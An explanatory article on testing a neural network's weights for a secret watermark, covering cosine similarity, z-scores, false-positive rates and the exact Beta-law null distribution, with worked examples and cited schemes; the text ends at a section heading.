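# Testing a neural network's weights for a watermark: cosine similarity, z-scores and the false-positive rate

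## What a watermark in a model's weights is, and what the test decides

A weight watermark is a hidden signal in the weights, or parameters, of a neural network. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output; a large language model has billions of them. The network's owner adds the signal so that anyone holding a secret key can recognise the model later. An owner who comes across a model of uncertain origin, the suspect model, can test its weights for the signal. The result is a statistical judgement, because any model's weights will resemble any secret pattern a little by chance, and the owner has to decide when the resemblance is too strong to be due to chance.

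A model's weights normally sit in tables, several to a layer, but the owner can also write them out in one long row, which is a vector. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, a million weights fix a point in a space of a million dimensions, where lengths and angles follow the same rules. To mark the model, the owner moves this point a short way in a random direction u, a vector of length one that is kept secret as the key. The owner then releases w + εu, where w is the original weights and the small number ε sets the size of the shift. A shift of length 1 spread evenly over a million weights raises or lowers each of them by only 0.001, and without u the changes look like noise. For someone who has u, the small changes add up to a total that shows in the cosine similarity, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how nearly two vectors point the same way.

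Such a shift can leave a model's behaviour almost unchanged. In *GaussMark*, Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025) added a small amount of random noise to one layer of several language models and found essentially no loss in quality. Networks have more weights than their task needs, so many slightly different settings perform about equally well. The size of the change still matters. In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) directly altered the weights of an image classifier that had already been trained. Its error on test images rose from 8.04% to 10.57% at the weakest setting that let them read the mark back without mistakes. When they built the mark in during training instead, the error was 7.97%, no worse than without a mark. Their watermark was a long string of bits, which constrains the weights in many directions at once, much more than a shift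 along a single direction does.

Only someone who has u can look for this mark, though an outsider may be able to tell that a model is marked. Uchida and colleagues saw no significant change in the overall spread of the weights when they used a random key. According to *RIGA* (2019), Wang and Kerschbaum later showed that the method does change the spread detectably. To make the mark harder to detect, *RIGA* trains the marked network against a second network that is trained to tell marked weights from ordinary ones.

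### Who runs the test, and on what

The most obvious reason to run the test is a leak. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but it was on BitTorrent within days. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large model called Miqu to the sharing site Hugging Face. The French company Mistral confirmed that the model was its own and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, use both episodes to argue that proof of ownership isn't enough, because it shows that someone leaked the model but not who. An owner who gives each licensee a copy with its own mark can test a leaked copy for each mark.

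A second motive is to enforce licences. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), the team behind Llama3-V released a model in 2024 that was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 without crediting it, then acknowledged the violation and withdrew the model under public scrutiny. If a team denied the copying, the original developers would need evidence from the model itself.

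Buyers and regulators may also want to know which model another was built from, even when nobody has broken a rule. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Models don't have passports*, point out that the publisher's name and country are a poor guide to a model's origin, since some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models start from weights that Alibaba trained. When several developers adapt a model in turn, each may want a record of their own contribution. Zhang, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *LineageMark*, designed a weight watermark for such chains. Each contributor checks for their mark with their own key and does not need the original model.

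All these people need the suspect model's weights, because the test compares u with the stored numbers and chatting with the model doesn't reveal them. They can download the weights of an openly released or leaked model, but those of a model behind a paid service are hard to get. Liu and colleagues mention court-ordered disclosure and grey-market purchases as ways to obtain them. The numbers must also be in the right order. Rearranging the filters of an image network, with matching changes in the next layer, leaves its output unchanged but scrambles the row of weights, which is why Uchida and colleagues averaged over the filters before reading their mark.

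The owner extracts a test vector, the list of numbers to compare with u, from the file. The vector can be the raw weights or, if the owner still has the unmarked base model, the differences between the suspect's weights and the base model's.

### Text watermarks, trigger inputs and fingerprints

Several other techniques have similar names. The best known is the text watermark, which marks what a model writes. In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, as described in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026), the software that runs the model picks a "green" part of the vocabulary at each step and makes those tokens (words or pieces of words) somewhat more likely. A detector counts the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, a 200-token text by a human author should contain about 100 of them, and 130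 would be unlikely to occur by chance. The detector doesn't use the weights. If the owner hands over the weights, the recipient can avoid the watermark by running the model with ordinary software.

Some schemes therefore put a text watermark into the weights. In *GaussMark* the key is a random shift of the weights, much like εu, but the detector tests text for the statistical trace of that shift. *OpenStamp* (2026) alters the model's last layer so that the model favours green tokens without outside software. Xu and colleagues class such methods with text watermarks because their purpose is to trace what the model wrote. They are relevant here because much of the careful work on false alarms was done on text watermarks, though it applies to weights only where the statistics match.

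A trigger watermark is a set of answers the model gives to a few secret inputs, called triggers. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) describes one for a lightweight type of classifier. The owner draws a random target label for each trigger and trains the model to give it. Because the targets are random, an unrelated classifier with ten possible labels has a one-in-ten chance of matching each one, however it tends to label inputs. On 20 triggers it should match about two, and the chance of matching ten or more is roughly seven in a million. The owner can run this check through a public interface, without access to the weights.

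A fingerprint, in the older and narrower sense, requires no marking, though Xu and colleagues use the term more broadly to include watermarks. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) defines fingerprinting in the narrower sense as matching without a key, based on features the model already has. For example, *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) summarises certain weight matrices by their singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. It finds that these summaries are similar for related models and distinct for unrelated ones.

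Fingerprints have the practical advantage of working on models that were never marked. Their drawback is that models can also be alike because they share an architecture or training data. For each of 22 Nemotron models with documented ancestry in Qwen, Alibaba's model family, Chang and colleagues listed the 15 models with the most similar weights. Qwen models filled 20.9% of those places but make up 12.0% of the whole catalogue. The difference is a real signal, but Chang and colleagues decline to treat their similarities as calibrated probabilities. With a weight watermark, the owner picks a secret direction at random. Nothing about architecture or data would push a model towards that direction, so the owner can calculate how much agreement chance alone would give for a model that had no contact with the key.

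### From image classifiers to language models

Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar credit the 2017 scheme of Uchida and colleagues as the first attempt to watermark a neural network. Uchida's team averaged the weights of one layer into a vector of 576 numbers and multiplied it by a secret matrix of random numbers with 256 rows. Each row acted as a direction, and the vector's projection onto it gave one bit, which was 1 if the projection was zero or more and 0 if it was negative. An extra term in the training objective adjusted the weights until all 256 bits had their intended values. The bits were still intact after the team deleted the smallest 65% of the layer's weights. Uchida and colleagues also remarked that the projections might serve as a confidence score for whether a watermark is present. The cosine test develops that idea, using a single direction and giving a yes-or-no answer.

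In *DeepSigns*, Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar (2018) objected that marks in weights hold limited information, that a third party can overwrite them, and that they are useless when a model can be reached only through an interface. They moved the mark into the activations, the intermediate values a network computes for a given input. This solved the access problem in some settings but made reading the mark depend on chosen inputs.

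The language-model scheme most similar to the cosine test comes from *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* by Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024). They add a random number to the last layer's bias for each token in the vocabulary, and the list of these numbers is the key. To check a suspect model, they subtract the original biases from its biases and take the inner product of the result with the key, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. They can also estimate this inner product from text alone, but detection is strongest when they have the weights.

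Much of the work of 2025 read marks from somewhere other than the weights. *GaussMark* and its successor *MarkTune* (2025) read them from text. *SEAL* (2025) uses cosine similarity to compare secret vectors with the model's internal states on chosen inputs. In 2026 *LineageMark* returned to projections of the weights and spread each bit over a group of them, so that later training would be less likely to erase it. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues merged a different combination of small pre-trained weight modules into each licensee's copy. They identify the licensee mainly by which parts of the network a secret prompt activates, and compare the weights directly as a second method. They traced copies with up to 100% accuracy when they had access to the weights, and with at least 98.8% from outputs alone.

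### The decision as a hypothesis test

Statisticians treat this question as a choice between two hypotheses. In *RandMark* (2026), a watermarking scheme for vision models, the null hypothesis is that the suspect model is not watermarked, and the alternative is that it is. The null is the default, like innocence in a criminal court, and the test rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

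Block and colleagues define the null hypothesis for text as independence between the text and the key, whoever or whatever produced the text. The same definition suits weights. A rival's model trained from scratch satisfies it, and so does a stolen copy of the owner's model from before it was marked. The test would correctly find no mark in that copy, because it decides only whether the weights carry the mark, not how the mark got there or who owns the model.

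The owner makes a false positive by declaring a watermark in a model that lacks it, and a miss by failing to detect one that is present. The false-positive rate and the miss rate are the probabilities of these errors, and power is one minus the miss rate. Requiring a higher score before declaring a watermark lowers the false-positive rate but raises the miss rate.

To judge a score, the owner must know the null distribution, which is the distribution of scores that arise without a watermark. The owner can calculate it or estimate it from reference models, which are known to lack the mark. The owner can also score the suspect against decoy keys, which are directions generated exactly as the real key was but never embedded in any model. Without some such comparison, a raw cosine similarity means little. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes the cosine between two models' weights as "uncalibrated"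 for this reason.

The null distribution often follows the normal curve, a symmetrical bell shape in which most values lie near the mean and few lie far from it. The mean and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, fully describe the curve. A z-score is the number of standard deviations a value lies above the mean. For example, if the heights of men in a town follow this curve with a mean of 175 cm and a standard deviation of 7 cm, a man of 189 cm has a z-score of 2. For the watermark test, the owner subtracts the null mean from the observed score and divides the result by the null standard deviation.

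The p-value is the probability of getting a score at least as high as the one observed if the weights have no watermark. Suppose a friend claims to foresee coin tosses and calls ten in a row correctly. Someone guessing would do this once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the p-value is about 0.001. This is not the probability that the friend was guessing, because if a thousand people guessed, one of them would probably get all ten right by luck. For a normal curve, each z-score corresponds to one p-value. A z-score of 2 gives a p-value of about 0.023, or one man in 44 in the town above.

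Finally, the test needs a threshold, the z-score at or above which the owner declares a watermark. It could be z = 4, which is four standard deviations above the null mean. The choice of threshold can change the verdict on a model. *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) reports ownership scores, on its own scale, against thresholds for several false-positive rates. A marked version of the language model Mistral-7B exceeded the threshold for one false positive in a million by 0.38, but narrowly missed the threshold for one in a hundred million. A marked DeepSeek-7B exceeded the stricter threshold by 3.06. Both thresholds come from theory. Nobody can score a hundred million unmarked language models to check the false-positive rate directly, so a rate that small depends on having the right formula for the null distribution.

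## How to compute the cosine similarity and turn it into a z-score

The owner has the suspect model's file and the secret direction u, and computes a single number from them in five steps.

1. Choose the layers. They must be the ones the owner marked, so the owner keeps a list of them with the key.
2. Write out the weights of those layers in one row, always in the same order, for example layer by layer and row by row within each table.
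3. If the unmarked base model is available, subtract its weights from the suspect's, position by position. The result is the test vector v. An owner who skips this step uses the raw row as v.
4. Compute the cosine similarity, c = (v·u)/‖v‖.
5. Compute the z-score, z = (c − null mean)/(null standard deviation).

In step 4, v·u is the dot product, another name for the inner product, and ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula doesn't divide by the length of u because u has length 1. If v is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), the dot product is 3, the length of v is 5 and the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6.

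The dot product detects the mark because the owner changed each weight by ε times the matching entry of u. Multiplying that change by the same entry gives ε times the entry's square, which is never negative, so the million contributions add up to exactly ε. The original weights have no relation to u, so their products with it are negative about as often as positive and mostly cancel out. If the row in step 2 is shifted by even one place, every weight is multiplied by the wrong entry of u and the score drops to the level of chance.

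### A worked example with a million weights

Suppose the marked layers hold one million weights with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. This standard deviation is realistic, since the variances that *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) gives for two layers of a traffic-sign classifier correspond to standard deviations of 0.025 to 0.026. The length of the row is 0.02 times the square root of a million, which is 20. The owner shifts the row by 0.12 along u, which changes a typical weight by 0.00012, less than 1% of its usual size.

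The owner finds an exact copy and tests its raw weights. The mark contributes 0.12 to the dot product, and the original weights contribute a chance amount, typically about 0.02 in either direction. The length is still almost exactly 20, so the cosine is about 0.12/20 = 0.006, which is an angle of 89.7 degrees, close to a right angle. With a million weights and a random direction, the null mean is 0 and the null standard deviation is 0.001 (one divided by the square root of the number of weights), so the z-score is about 6. The chance contribution typically moves the score up or down by about 1, so a score between 5 and 7 would be normal for this mark.

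Next, suppose someone has fine-tuned the copy (trained it further on new data), which moved the weights by a length of 1 in a direction unrelated to u. This time the owner subtracts the base, so the original weights cancel and v is the mark plus the change from fine-tuning. Its length is the square root of 1² + 0.12², or about 1.007. The cosine is 0.12/1.007, about 0.119, and z is about 119.

| Test vector | Fine-tuning after marking | Length of v | Cosine | z |
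|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | none | 20 | 0.006 | 6 |
| Raw weights | length 1 | 20.02 | 0.006 | 6 |
| Raw weights | length 20 | 28.3 | 0.004 | 4 |
| Difference from base | none | 0.12 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Difference from base | length 1 | 1.007 | 0.119 | 119 |
| Difference from base | length 20 | 20 | 0.006 | 6 |

The dot product is 0.12 in every row of the table, apart from random variation. Only the length of v changes, and a longer v scores lower because it contains more material unrelated to the watermark. Fine-tuning would have to move the weights by a distance equal to their original length before the difference scored as low as the raw weights of an exact copy.

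### Raw weights or the difference from the base

*Audio Watermarking over the Air With Modulated Self-Correlation* (2019) applies the same algebra to audio. It splits a standard detector's score into the key's overlap with the original sound, its overlap with noise, and the watermark itself. In a model, the original weights replace the sound and later fine-tuning replaces the noise. Subtracting the original weights removes their overlap with the key, which is typically 0.02 in the example. The overlap with the fine-tuning remains, but it is typically only 0.001 for a fine-tuning change of length 1.

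*TATTOOED* (Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues, 2022) uses this subtraction to read a watermark. The method stores the weights from just before marking, then adds many scaled-down random patterns of +1s and −1s, one for each bit of a message. To read a bit, it subtracts the stored weights from the suspect model's weights and takes the dot product of the result with that bit's pattern. The sign of the dot product gives the bit.

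The drawback is that the owner has to keep the base secret for as long as the watermark matters. The released model minus the base is εu, so anyone who has both files can compute the key. Christ and colleagues point out that a thief who knew the original weights could remove the mark most efficiently by moving straight back towards them. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the owner releases only marked copies. A developer who adapts a public model should therefore mark the adapted version rather than the public one, and keep the copy from just before marking as the base, since nobody else has it.

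Sometimes there is no base to subtract, and the test uses the raw weights. Uchida and colleagues built their mark in during training, so no unmarked version of the finished network ever existed. There is also no base when someone else trains the model. In *Radioactive data*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) marked images instead of a model, to find out later whether anybody had trained on them. They altered the images of each class slightly to move a network's internal description of them along a secret direction. A classifier trained on those images tends to pick up the direction in the weights it uses to recognise the class, and the test takes the cosine between those weights and the secret direction. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the p-value was below one in 10,000 even when only 1% of the training images carried the mark. The score is the same as for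 a mark added directly to the weights, but because this mark enters through the data, the result is weak evidence of how strong a direct shift must be.

Raw weights are also more convenient when an outside examiner runs the test, since the owner doesn't have to hand over the base. Subtracting the base does no harm if the suspect is unrelated. The difference between two unrelated weight vectors, each of length 20, has a length of about 28, and its cosine with u is still around 0.001 by chance. The owner should therefore have a private base subtracted if one exists and whoever runs the test may see it, and otherwise use the raw score.

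### Why the score divides by the length

The detector of Christ and colleagues, which compares the change in a model's last-layer biases with the key, stops at the dot product. A token's bias is a constant that the model adds to that token's score at every step, so raising it makes the token more likely. The key, Δ, holds one number for each of the n tokens in the vocabulary, drawn from a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With v as the change in biases, Christ and colleagues declare a watermark if two conditions hold:

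- the dot product v·Δ is at least τσ²n, where τ is a constant;
- the distance between v and Δ is at most ½σ²n.

In an untouched copy, v equals Δ, so the dot product is the squared length of Δ, which is about 12,500 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and σ = 0.5. The constant τ is the fraction of that value that a suspect must reach, so τ = 0.4 gives a cut-off of 5,000. The unmarked original has a dot product of exactly 0 because its v is zero.

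For an unrelated model, v·Δ varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ‖v‖. If the suspect's biases typically differ from the original's by 1, v has a length of about 224, and the cut-off of 5,000 is 45 standard deviations above zero. If they typically differ by 10, the cut-off is only 4.5 standard deviations above zero. The test's false-positive rate therefore depends on how much the suspect's biases differ from the original's.

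The distance condition only loosely limits this problem. In this example it allows a distance of 6,250, at which the biases would typically be off by 28 and the model would be useless. Christ and colleagues base their proof that false positives are rare on the distance condition alone, and in that proof they use a different limit, ½σn. The argument fails for the unmarked original, which lies only about 112 from the marked biases and meets the condition with either limit. The dot product rules it out instead. Their experiments don't settle how well the weight detector works, because they tested the version that reads text.

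Dividing by the length makes an unrelated suspect's chance of reaching a given z the same whether its biases differ from the original's by 1 or by 10. For an untouched copy, the cosine is 1 and the null standard deviation for 50,000 numbers is about 0.0045, so z is about 224.

Dividing by the length also protects against rescaling. Sablayrolles and colleagues note that rescaling doesn't affect what a neural network computes. In many networks, someone can multiply all the weights of one layer by 10, divide those of the next layer by 10, and get the same outputs as before. Suppose a thief does this in the worked example, and all million marked weights grow tenfold. The raw dot product rises from 0.12 to 1.2. An unmarked model with a chance overlap of 0.02 would rise to 0.2, above the marked model's original 0.12. If the thief shrinks the weights tenfold instead, the marked model's dot product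 falls to 0.012, within the ordinary range for unmarked models. The marked model's cosine stays at 0.006 throughout, because its dot product and length grow or shrink together.

The owner loses this protection when subtracting the base from a rescaled copy. If the thief has doubled the weights, subtracting the base once leaves a full copy of the base in v. In the fine-tuned example, the mark in v doubles to 0.24, but the length of v grows from 1 to 20, and z falls from 119 to 12. The owner has to undo the rescaling first, for instance by multiplying the suspect by the factor that brings it closest to the base. Liu and colleagues do something similar before they subtract. They use products of pairs of weight matrices, which stay the same when one matrix grows and the other shrinks to match, and fit whatever remains by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors.

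Some schemes deal with scale in other ways. Pagnotta and colleagues embed 200 known bits in front of the message and use the average dot product for those bits as a reference for the rest. Liu and colleagues estimate a coefficient for each possible mark, which is near 1 if the mark is intact and near 0 if it is absent. With a single direction, this amounts to dividing the dot product by the size of the original shift, which gives 0.12/0.12 = 1 in the worked example. Fine-tuning makes the coefficient noisier but doesn't lower it on average. The coefficient is a good measure of how much of the mark survives, but the owner still needs to compare it with its null distribution to judge whether chance could explain the result.

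### One score for all layers, or one for each

The simplest choice is a single cosine over all the marked layers. Pagnotta and colleagues read each bit from one long row of selected weights, and Liu and colleagues fit their coefficients to all the altered parts of the network at once. Pooling the layers helps because weak evidence from each one adds up. Suppose the million weights in the example come from ten layers of 100,000 each. In each layer the raw cosine is again 0.006, but the null standard deviation is 0.0032, so the z-score is only 1.9, which about one unmarked layer in 35 would reach. Together, the ten layers give a z-score of 6, which an unmarked model would reach about once in a billion tests.

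Pooling works poorly when one layer's vector is much longer than the others, because that layer dominates the result. Suppose someone also replaces one of the ten layers in the example's fine-tuned copy and trains the new layer from scratch. The mark survives in the other nine layers, but the new layer differs from the base by a length of about 9, while fine-tuning changed the rest by less than 1. The pooled z-score drops from 119 to 12. If the owner scores the layers separately, each of the nine intact layers has a z-score of about 38, and the replaced layer has a z-score near zero.

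Rescaling can cause a milder version of the same problem. If the mark covers two equal layers and a thief multiplies one by 10 and divides the other by 10, the larger layer dominates a pooled cosine. The raw z-score then falls from 6 to 4.3, about what one layer would give alone. Cosines computed separately for each layer don't change.

To score a layer separately, the owner takes the part of u that belongs to it and scales that part to length one. One way to combine the z-scores, which works for layers of any size, is to add them and divide by the square root of the number of layers. Ten scores of 1.9 again give 6, and in the example with the replaced layer the combined score is about 107, close to the original 119.

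Sablayrolles and colleagues compute one cosine for each class of images and combine the resulting p-values with a method Ronald Fisher published in 1925. They add the natural logarithms of the p-values and multiply the sum by −2. If there is no mark and the k tests are independent, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which they use to find the combined p-value. Their tests are independent because each class has its own random direction.

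Fisher's method gives great weight to a few very small p-values, which suits a watermark that survives in only some layers. When the evidence is spread evenly, it is less sensitive than adding the z-scores. For ten layers, each with a z-score of 1.9, Fisher's method gives a p-value of about one in eight million, compared with one in a billion from adding the z-scores. Since most changes to a model affect some layers more than others, separate scores are the safer choice, as long as the owner chooses how to combine them before seeing any results. Trying several methods and keeping the smallest p-value would make a false positive more likely.

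### GaussMark applies similar arithmetic to text

In GaussMark, Block and colleagues draw each entry of the key ξ, the noise they add to one layer's weights, from a normal curve of standard deviation σ. To test a piece of text, the owner runs it through the unmarked base model and works out, for each weight in the chosen layer, how quickly the logarithm of the text's probability would rise if that weight increased slightly. This list of numbers is the gradient, g. The score is

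ψ = (ξ·g)/(σ‖g‖).

The gradient g takes the place of the test vector. If the marked model wrote the text, the text will usually be somewhat more probable under weights shifted by ξ than under the original weights, so g tends to have a positive cosine with ξ. If the text is unrelated to the key, the score ψ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so it is already a z-score. The length of ξ is about σ times the square root of the number of weights, so ψ is roughly the cosine between ξ and g multiplied by that square root. In the worked example, the same multiplication turns 0.006 into 6.

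Block and colleagues derived this formula as an approximation. Ideally, the owner would compare the text's probability under the marked model with its average probability over all the keys they might have drawn, but that average is hard to compute. For a small shift, the change in the log-probability is close to ξ·g, which takes only one forward and one backward pass through the base model to compute. Detection takes less than a second for 1,000 tokens. The approximation worsens as the shift grows, and they found that the test loses power when σ is too large. The approximation error doesn't affect the false-positive rate, because the score's null distribution stays the same.

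Strictly, the formula also needs the prompt that produced the text, but the owner seldom has that prompt. Block and colleagues found that the p-values changed little when they corrupted the prompt. *MarkTune* leaves the prompt out of the score and uses this score as a reward in further training, so that the model learns to write text with a stronger trace of the key.

Text reveals the shift only indirectly, and short passages may not reveal enough to detect it. An owner who obtained the file of a model marked this way could instead subtract the base layer from the marked layer and compute the cosine similarity between the difference and ξ, which would be 1 for an untouched copy.

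## The distribution of the score when the secret direction is random

The null standard deviation of 0.001 in the worked example, for a million weights, comes from the random choice of the key. It can be used to calculate only one of two quantities that are both called the "false-positive rate". *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two for image watermarks, and the same distinction applies to weights.

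- **The rate over keys.** The suspect model stays fixed and the owner draws a key at random. How often does the score reach the threshold?
- **The rate over models.** The key stays fixed and somebody picks an unwatermarked model at random. How often does the score reach the threshold?

A lottery shows why the answers can differ. The key is like the winning numbers, and the unwatermarked models are like the tickets. Every ticket has the same chance of winning before the draw, however its buyer chose the numbers, but once the numbers are drawn, the share of tickets that win depends on which numbers buyers tend to choose. Many people play birthdays, so a draw with no number above 31 tends to produce more winners.

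Gesny and colleagues consider the false-positive rate over keys relevant when each customer's copy carries its own randomly drawn key, and the rate over models relevant when a single key protects everything. They find the rate over keys easier to calculate accurately, because the owner knows how the key was made, while the distribution of all images is unknown. The distribution of all unwatermarked models is also unknown.

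### Why the standard deviation is 1/√d

Let d be the number of entries in the test vector v. To make a key, the owner draws d numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and divides the resulting vector by its length. This gives a unit vector u that is equally likely to point in any direction, which is partly why Block and colleagues chose normally distributed numbers for GaussMark.

Because no direction is special, rotating v doesn't change the distribution of its cosine with u. We can therefore rotate v until it lies along the first axis, where the cosine is simply u₁, the first entry of the key. The key u is exactly as likely as its opposite, −u, so the mean of u₁ is 0. The squares of the d entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which for a million weights is 0.001, and the z-score is

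z = c√d.

Keys with the same cosine c form a slice of the sphere, like a circle of latitude on a globe, and the slices are largest near the equator (c = 0). *Beyond Bit Matching* (Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard, 2026) uses the size of the slices to derive that the probability density of c in d dimensions is proportional to (1 − c²)^((d−3)/2). Equivalently, (1 + c)/2 follows a Beta distribution, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, with both parameters equal to (d − 1)/2. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine is equally likely. In a million dimensions, only about 6 keys in 100,000 have a cosine more than 0.004 from zero.

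When d is large, this density is almost the same as exp(−dc²/2), a normal curve with standard deviation 1/√d. Under the normal curve, the chance of z = 4 or more is 3.2 in 100,000. The exact chance is 3.0 in 100,000 for d = 1,024 and 1.7 in 100,000 for d = 100, so the normal curve overstates the risk of a false positive at this threshold. A cosine can't exceed 1, so z can't exceed √d, and a test vector with fewer than 16 entries can't reach z = 4. Nurlanov and colleagues, who compare vectors of 1,024 numbers extracted from images, use the exact distribution to set a threshold for one false positive in a million, which is a cosine of 0.148, or a z-score of about 4.7.

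For a positive cosine c, the exact p-value is

p = ½[1 − I(c²; ½, (d−1)/2)],

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistical software can compute. Anyone copying the formula from the literature should check it against this one. The version printed by Sablayrolles and colleagues gives the probability that the cosine lies between −c and c, and the version in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* has its sign rule reversed. *Watermarking Images in Self-Supervised Latent Spaces* (2021) omits the ½ deliberately, because its detector also accepts strongly negative cosines, which doubles the false-positive rate. An owner who shifted the weights towards u has no reason to count negative scores.

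### Why the weights don't matter

The derivation used no property of v, so the Beta law holds even if the weights are skewed, strongly correlated or mostly zero. It requires only that the owner drew the key uniformly and independently of the suspect model.

Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, prove the same kind of guarantee for a watermark in text. Their key is a random list of word pairs, and they edit a dataset so that these pairs occur together more often. They then check whether a suspect model's writing favours the listed pairs over others. They show that, for any fixed text from the suspect model, at most a fraction α of all possible keys would give a p-value of α or less. The same bound therefore holds on average over any collection of texts produced without knowledge of the key. They contrast this with STAMP, an earlier method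 that uses a t-test to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the released text and to private rewordings of it. On models that had never seen the watermarked data, STAMP's false-positive rate sometimes exceeded its nominal level.

Block and colleagues explain that with a narrower null hypothesis, covering only text from the unmarked base model, their test could have flagged a human author whose style differed enough from the model's. A test of weights calibrated only on unmarked copies of the owner's model could likewise flag an unmarked model from another company.

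Independence fails if the owner picks the key after seeing the suspect. It can also fail when the owner prepares the test vector. A thief may shuffle the neurons, so the owner may reorder the suspect's neurons to find the best match. If the owner matches them to the marked release, which contains εu, the chosen order depends slightly on the key, and this can raise the score of an innocent model. Matching them to the unmarked base avoids this.

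### Keys made of random signs

Some owners use a simpler key in which every entry is +1 or −1 at random, divided by √d to give it length one. *TATTOOED* (Pagnotta and colleagues) uses patterns of this kind. The cosine still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, but the key can point only towards the corners of a cube, so the rotation argument no longer works and the shape of the null distribution depends on the test vector.

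If v is scaled to length one and its entries are a₁, a₂ and so on, the z-score is s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …, where each s is a random sign. If v had only two non-zero entries of equal size, both random signs would match the signs of those entries a quarter of the time, and z would be √2, about 1.41. Under a normal distribution, a score at least that high occurs only 7.9% of the time.

A bound due to Wassily Hoeffding covers every possible test vector. *Biased halfspaces, noise sensitivity, and local Chernoff inequalities* (2017) states it for weighted sums like this one: the probability of a score of z or more is at most exp(−z²/2). At z = 4 that is about 3.4 in 10,000. The proof is short:

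1. Pick any positive number λ and consider the average of exp(λS), where S is the random score. The signs are independent, so this average is the product of one factor for each entry.
2. The factor for an entry a is the average of exp(λa) and exp(−λa), which is never more than exp(λ²a²/2). The squares of the entries add up to 1, so the whole product is at most exp(λ²/2).
3. If S reaches z with probability P, the average of exp(λS) is at least P·exp(λz). Hence P is at most exp(λ²/2 − λz).
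4. The choice λ = z makes this limit as small as possible and gives exp(−z²/2).

Bentkus and Dzindzalieta (2013), in *A tight Gaussian bound for weighted sums of Rademacher random variables*, prove the stronger result that the probability is never more than about 3.178 times the normal probability. At z = 4, this makes it at most about 1 in 10,000. No smaller constant works for every vector, because the example with two equal entries reaches the limit exactly (3.178 × 7.9% is 25%).

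With a million weights of similar size, the true false-positive rate at z = 4 is probably close to the normal approximation of 3.2 in 100,000. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which bounds the error of that approximation, is too weak to prove this. For a million normally distributed weights, it allows an error of about 0.0009, which is 28 times the estimated rate. An owner who wants a guarantee should therefore quote 1 in 10,000 for a random-sign key, or draw the key from a normal distribution and use the Beta law.

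### Radioactive data

In their test for marked training images, Sablayrolles and colleagues applied the Beta law to the cosine between each class's weights and its secret direction. The null hypothesis is that the classifier was trained only on ordinary images.

The ResNet-18 network used to mark the images describes each image with 512 numbers, so each test vector has 512 entries and the null standard deviation of the cosine for one class is 1/√512, or about 0.044. A single class rarely gives a clear answer, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and Fisher's method combines their p-values. If the evidence is spread evenly across the classes, an average cosine of about 0.006, roughly an eighth of a standard deviation, is enough for a combined p-value of one in 10,000.

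A network trained from scratch represents images differently from the marking network, so its weights can't be compared with the keys directly. Sablayrolles and colleagues ran both networks on unmarked images that neither had been trained on. They used least squares to find the matrix that best converts the suspect's representations into the marking network's, then used it to express the suspect's class weights in the marking network's coordinates. This changes the test vectors considerably, but it doesn't use the keys, so the Beta law still applies.

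| Classifier tested | p-value, 1% of images marked | p-value, 2% of images marked |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, only the last layer retrained | 10⁻³⁸ | 10⁻¹³⁸ |
| ResNet-18, trained from scratch | 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| DenseNet-121, trained from scratch | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| VGG-16, trained from scratch | 0.007 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Imitation of a marked ResNet-18, trained on its outputs | 0.03 | 0.0009 |

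The mark was by far the strongest when the descriptions stayed fixed and only the last layer was trained on the marked images. It was also detectable in architectures not used for the marking, though the evidence from VGG-16 was weak when 1% of the images were marked. The mark was weaker when the marking network had been trained on a different kind of image. On Places205, a collection of scene photographs, marking 10% of the images with a network trained on ImageNet gave a p-value of 0.0005.

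As a check, the team tested two publicly available networks that had never seen marked images and got p-values of 15% and 51%. Without a mark, p-values should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and these two are consistent with that. But two results are too few to confirm a false-positive rate of one in 10,000.

Tekgul and Asokan (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings*, repeated the experiment on smaller datasets. The test on weights was less effective with 30 or fewer classes, or with 500 or fewer images per class. Having fewer classes weakens the test because there are fewer cosines to combine. With 10 classes instead of 1,000, the average cosine has to be about ten times as large to give the same combined evidence.

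Tekgul and Asokan got stronger results by verifying with the marked images instead of the held-out ones. But the marking network's descriptions of those images are shifted along the keys, so the conversion matrix depends on the keys too. The Beta law no longer follows, even for a classifier that never saw a marked image, so the null distribution would have to come from reference models.

### When the key is fixed

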